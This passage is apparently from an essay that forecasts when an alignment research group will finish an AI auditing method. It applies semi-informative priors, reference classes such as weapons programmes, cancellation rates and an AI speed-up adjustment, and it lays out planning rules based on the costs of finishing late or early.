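A forecaster usually has some idea of how hard a problem is before anyone starts work on it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives a way to include that idea in a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91 percent in the first ten. Those probabilities were unreasonably high for 1956, and the excess optimism carries over into forecasts made today.

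Davidson's **semi-informative prior** has four inputs:

- the date when the clock starts
- what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year or a given increase in total research effort
- the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success in the first trial
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate

A forecaster who is more confident in the starting estimate uses more virtual successes. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the chance of success begins at 1 in 100 per year. After 100 years of failure, it falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success.

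With one virtual success, the method reduces to a small change in the earlier formula. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *m* years, most terms cancel, and the chance of success becomes

m / (M + T + m)

where *M* is N − 1. *M* has a simple meaning. It is the number of years of work that the forecaster, before anyone had started, would have thought gave even odds of success. An *M* of zero gives Sevilla and Erdil's rule, and a larger *M* works like extra years of failure at the start of the record. As a check, Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 makes *M* 299. With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4 percent, which matches his result.

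The forecaster still has to choose *M*. Davidson recommends listing several reference classes, working out what each implies, and weighting them by relevance. One of his classes consists of 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. With an *M* of 75, counting from the end of 2016, the audit method has a 4 percent chance of success within four years and 7 percent within six. This class is probably too pessimistic for a single auditing tool. An *M* of 10, meaning even odds of success within the first ten years of work, gives 17 and 23 percent.

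The start date also matters less when *M* is high. With an *M* of 75, moving the start from 2016 to 2000 lowers the six-year chance only from 7 to 6 percent.

Changing the unit of effort can matter more. Davidson found that counting trials by researchers' work or computing power, both of which were growing fast, raised his estimates by a factor of two to four. If alignment researchers do as much work in the next four years as in the previous ten, measuring *T* and *m* in researcher-years raises the four-year chance from 29 to 50 percent.

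Davidson's method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to the goal. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. Paul Christiano's far higher odds for superintelligence suggest how much that evidence can matter. The formula for the audit method also leaves out the AuditBench scores, so its result is a starting point that a forecaster should adjust as auditors improve.

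### Allowing for cancellation

All ten weapons entered service, so we can't use their ratios to estimate the chance that a sponsor gives up. *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015) counts cancellations among 278 major American weapons programmes approved for full development between 1970 and 2007. Sponsors cancelled 53 of them (19 percent), after a median of 4.3 years.

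If the audit programme has a 20 percent chance of being cancelled, regardless of how long the work would take, its chance of finishing within six years falls from 70 to 56 percent, and within ten years from 100 to 80 percent. The median is still six years, but there is no longer any date by which the programme has a 90 percent chance of finishing.

The true risk of cancellation could easily be higher for alignment research. Superalignment and the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI are too few cases to estimate a rate from, but a 50 percent chance of cancellation is worth testing. With that assumption, the chance of reaching the milestone within six years falls to 35 percent.

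Cost overruns explain only part of why sponsors cancel programmes. Among programmes with usable cost data, the Pentagon cancelled 20 percent of those whose costs had grown by at least half and about 12 percent of the rest. Cancellations also cluster, with about 60 percent falling in two periods of deep budget cuts. If an AI company runs short of money, several of its safety programmes could end at once, and a group could lose both its own programme and another it depends on.

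The other two forecasts need no such correction, because a problem that one team abandons still counts as unsolved. However, they give the chance that anyone succeeds, which is higher than the chance that this particular group does.

### Adding AI without counting it twice

AI will probably speed up some of the work. If the work that takes up half of the programme's calendar time goes five times as fast, the bottleneck formula implies that the whole programme takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 times as long. Six years of work at the new pace would then equal ten years at the old one, and four years would equal about 6.7.

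Under this adjustment, the forecast based on weapons has eight of the ten cases finishing within four years and all ten within six, ignoring cancellation. But the adjustment is valid only if the group made its plan without counting on AI. A group planning in late 2026 has almost certainly assumed that agents will write its code and run many of its experiments, so its four-year plan already includes the speed-up. Shortening the forecast again would count the speed-up twice, so the right figures are still 0 and 70 percent before cancellation.

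One way to find out whether the plan already includes the speed-up from AI agents is to ask the group how long it would have planned for the same work without them. If the group says four years, the forecast still has to be adjusted for the speed-up. If it says between six and seven years, the plan already includes it.

The conjectures and the field's own record aren't based on the group's plan, so adding the speed-up to them involves no double counting. The speed-up raises the chance of success within four years of 2016 from 29 to 40 percent, and within six years from 38 to 50 percent.

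The size of the speed-up is a guess. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found clear acceleration in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities, but not in making algorithms more efficient. The study tracked seven efforts of that last kind, including chess engines, text compression and the training of small language models. Language models had contributed to the records in two of the seven, but neither sped up comparably. Building an audit method involves a lot of similar trial-and-error improvement, so a fivefold speed-up of half the work may be too high an estimate.

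### Which choice changes the forecast most

The table shows the chance of success by the end of 2030 and 2032. The last two columns add the AI speed-up, which is appropriate for the weapons only if the plan did not already account for AI.

| Basis of the forecast | 4 years | 6 years | 4 years, with speed-up | 6 years, with speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weapons, no cancellation | 0% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
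| Ten weapons, 20% cancelled | 0% | 56% | 64% | 80% |
| Ten weapons, 50% cancelled | 0% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Conjectures | 2.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Field's record from 2016 | 29% | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Field's record from 2000 | 13% | 19% | 20% | 28% |
| Record from 2016, *M* = 10 | 17% | 23% | 25% | 33% |
| Record from 2016, *M* = 75 | 4% | 7% | 7% | 11% |

The choice of reference class affects the forecast for the six-year date most, moving it from 3.5 to 70 percent. Changing the start date from 2016 to 2000 moves it by 19 percentage points, and including a 20 percent chance of cancellation moves it by 14.

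The AI speed-up changes the forecast for the planned date the most. Adding it to the weapons class raises the chance of finishing on time from 0 to 80 percent, a bigger difference than between any two classes without it. What the group assumed when it made its plan can therefore matter more than all the historical data.

### Using the forecast

The group should choose its classes and write down its reasons before anyone looks up the numbers, because someone who had already seen the table could justify almost any forecast by choosing a suitable row. It helps if one person picks the classes and another does the calculations.

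The group should report the range as well as a single figure. Marshall and Meckling similarly suggested in 1962 that every cost estimate should come with its typical bias and spread. This example assumes that the group's plan already includes AI, so that only the conjectures and the field's record need the speed-up, and that the weapons carry a 20 percent risk of cancellation. The chance of reaching the milestone within six years is then 56 percent based on the weapons, 50 percent based on the field's record since 2016 and 6 percent based on the conjectures. Weighting the three equally gives a combined chance of 15 percent within four years, 37 percent within six and 51 percent within ten. The median date is about the end of 2036, six years later than planned.

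At agreed checkpoints, the group should test its method on a few of the secret models and update the weights. Missing the 2030 date would raise the weight on the weapons from 33 to 39 percent, because every one of them was late too. If the group was still working without success at the end of 2032, the weight on the weapons would fall to about 17 percent and that on the conjectures would rise to 54 percent, assuming that cancellation is equally likely whichever class is right. The group should also revise the speed-up as evidence comes in.

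Anyone who depends on the audit method has to decide which date to plan on. The median is the right choice only if being late costs as much as allowing too much time. If each year of lateness costs *L* and each unnecessary year of waiting costs *E*, the cheapest date is the one by which the chance of success reaches

L / (L + E)

A company that expects lateness to be four times as costly as earliness should therefore plan on the date with an 80 percent chance of success. Based on the weapons alone, that means allowing 6.4 years if nobody cancels the programme and ten years if there is a 20 percent risk of cancellation.

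The combined forecast stays below 80 percent this century because of the weapons' risk of cancellation and the weight on the conjectures. A company that accepted these weights could not make its plans safe by choosing a later date. It would need a second way of finding faults, or a commitment not to release certain models until some audit method had passed the test.
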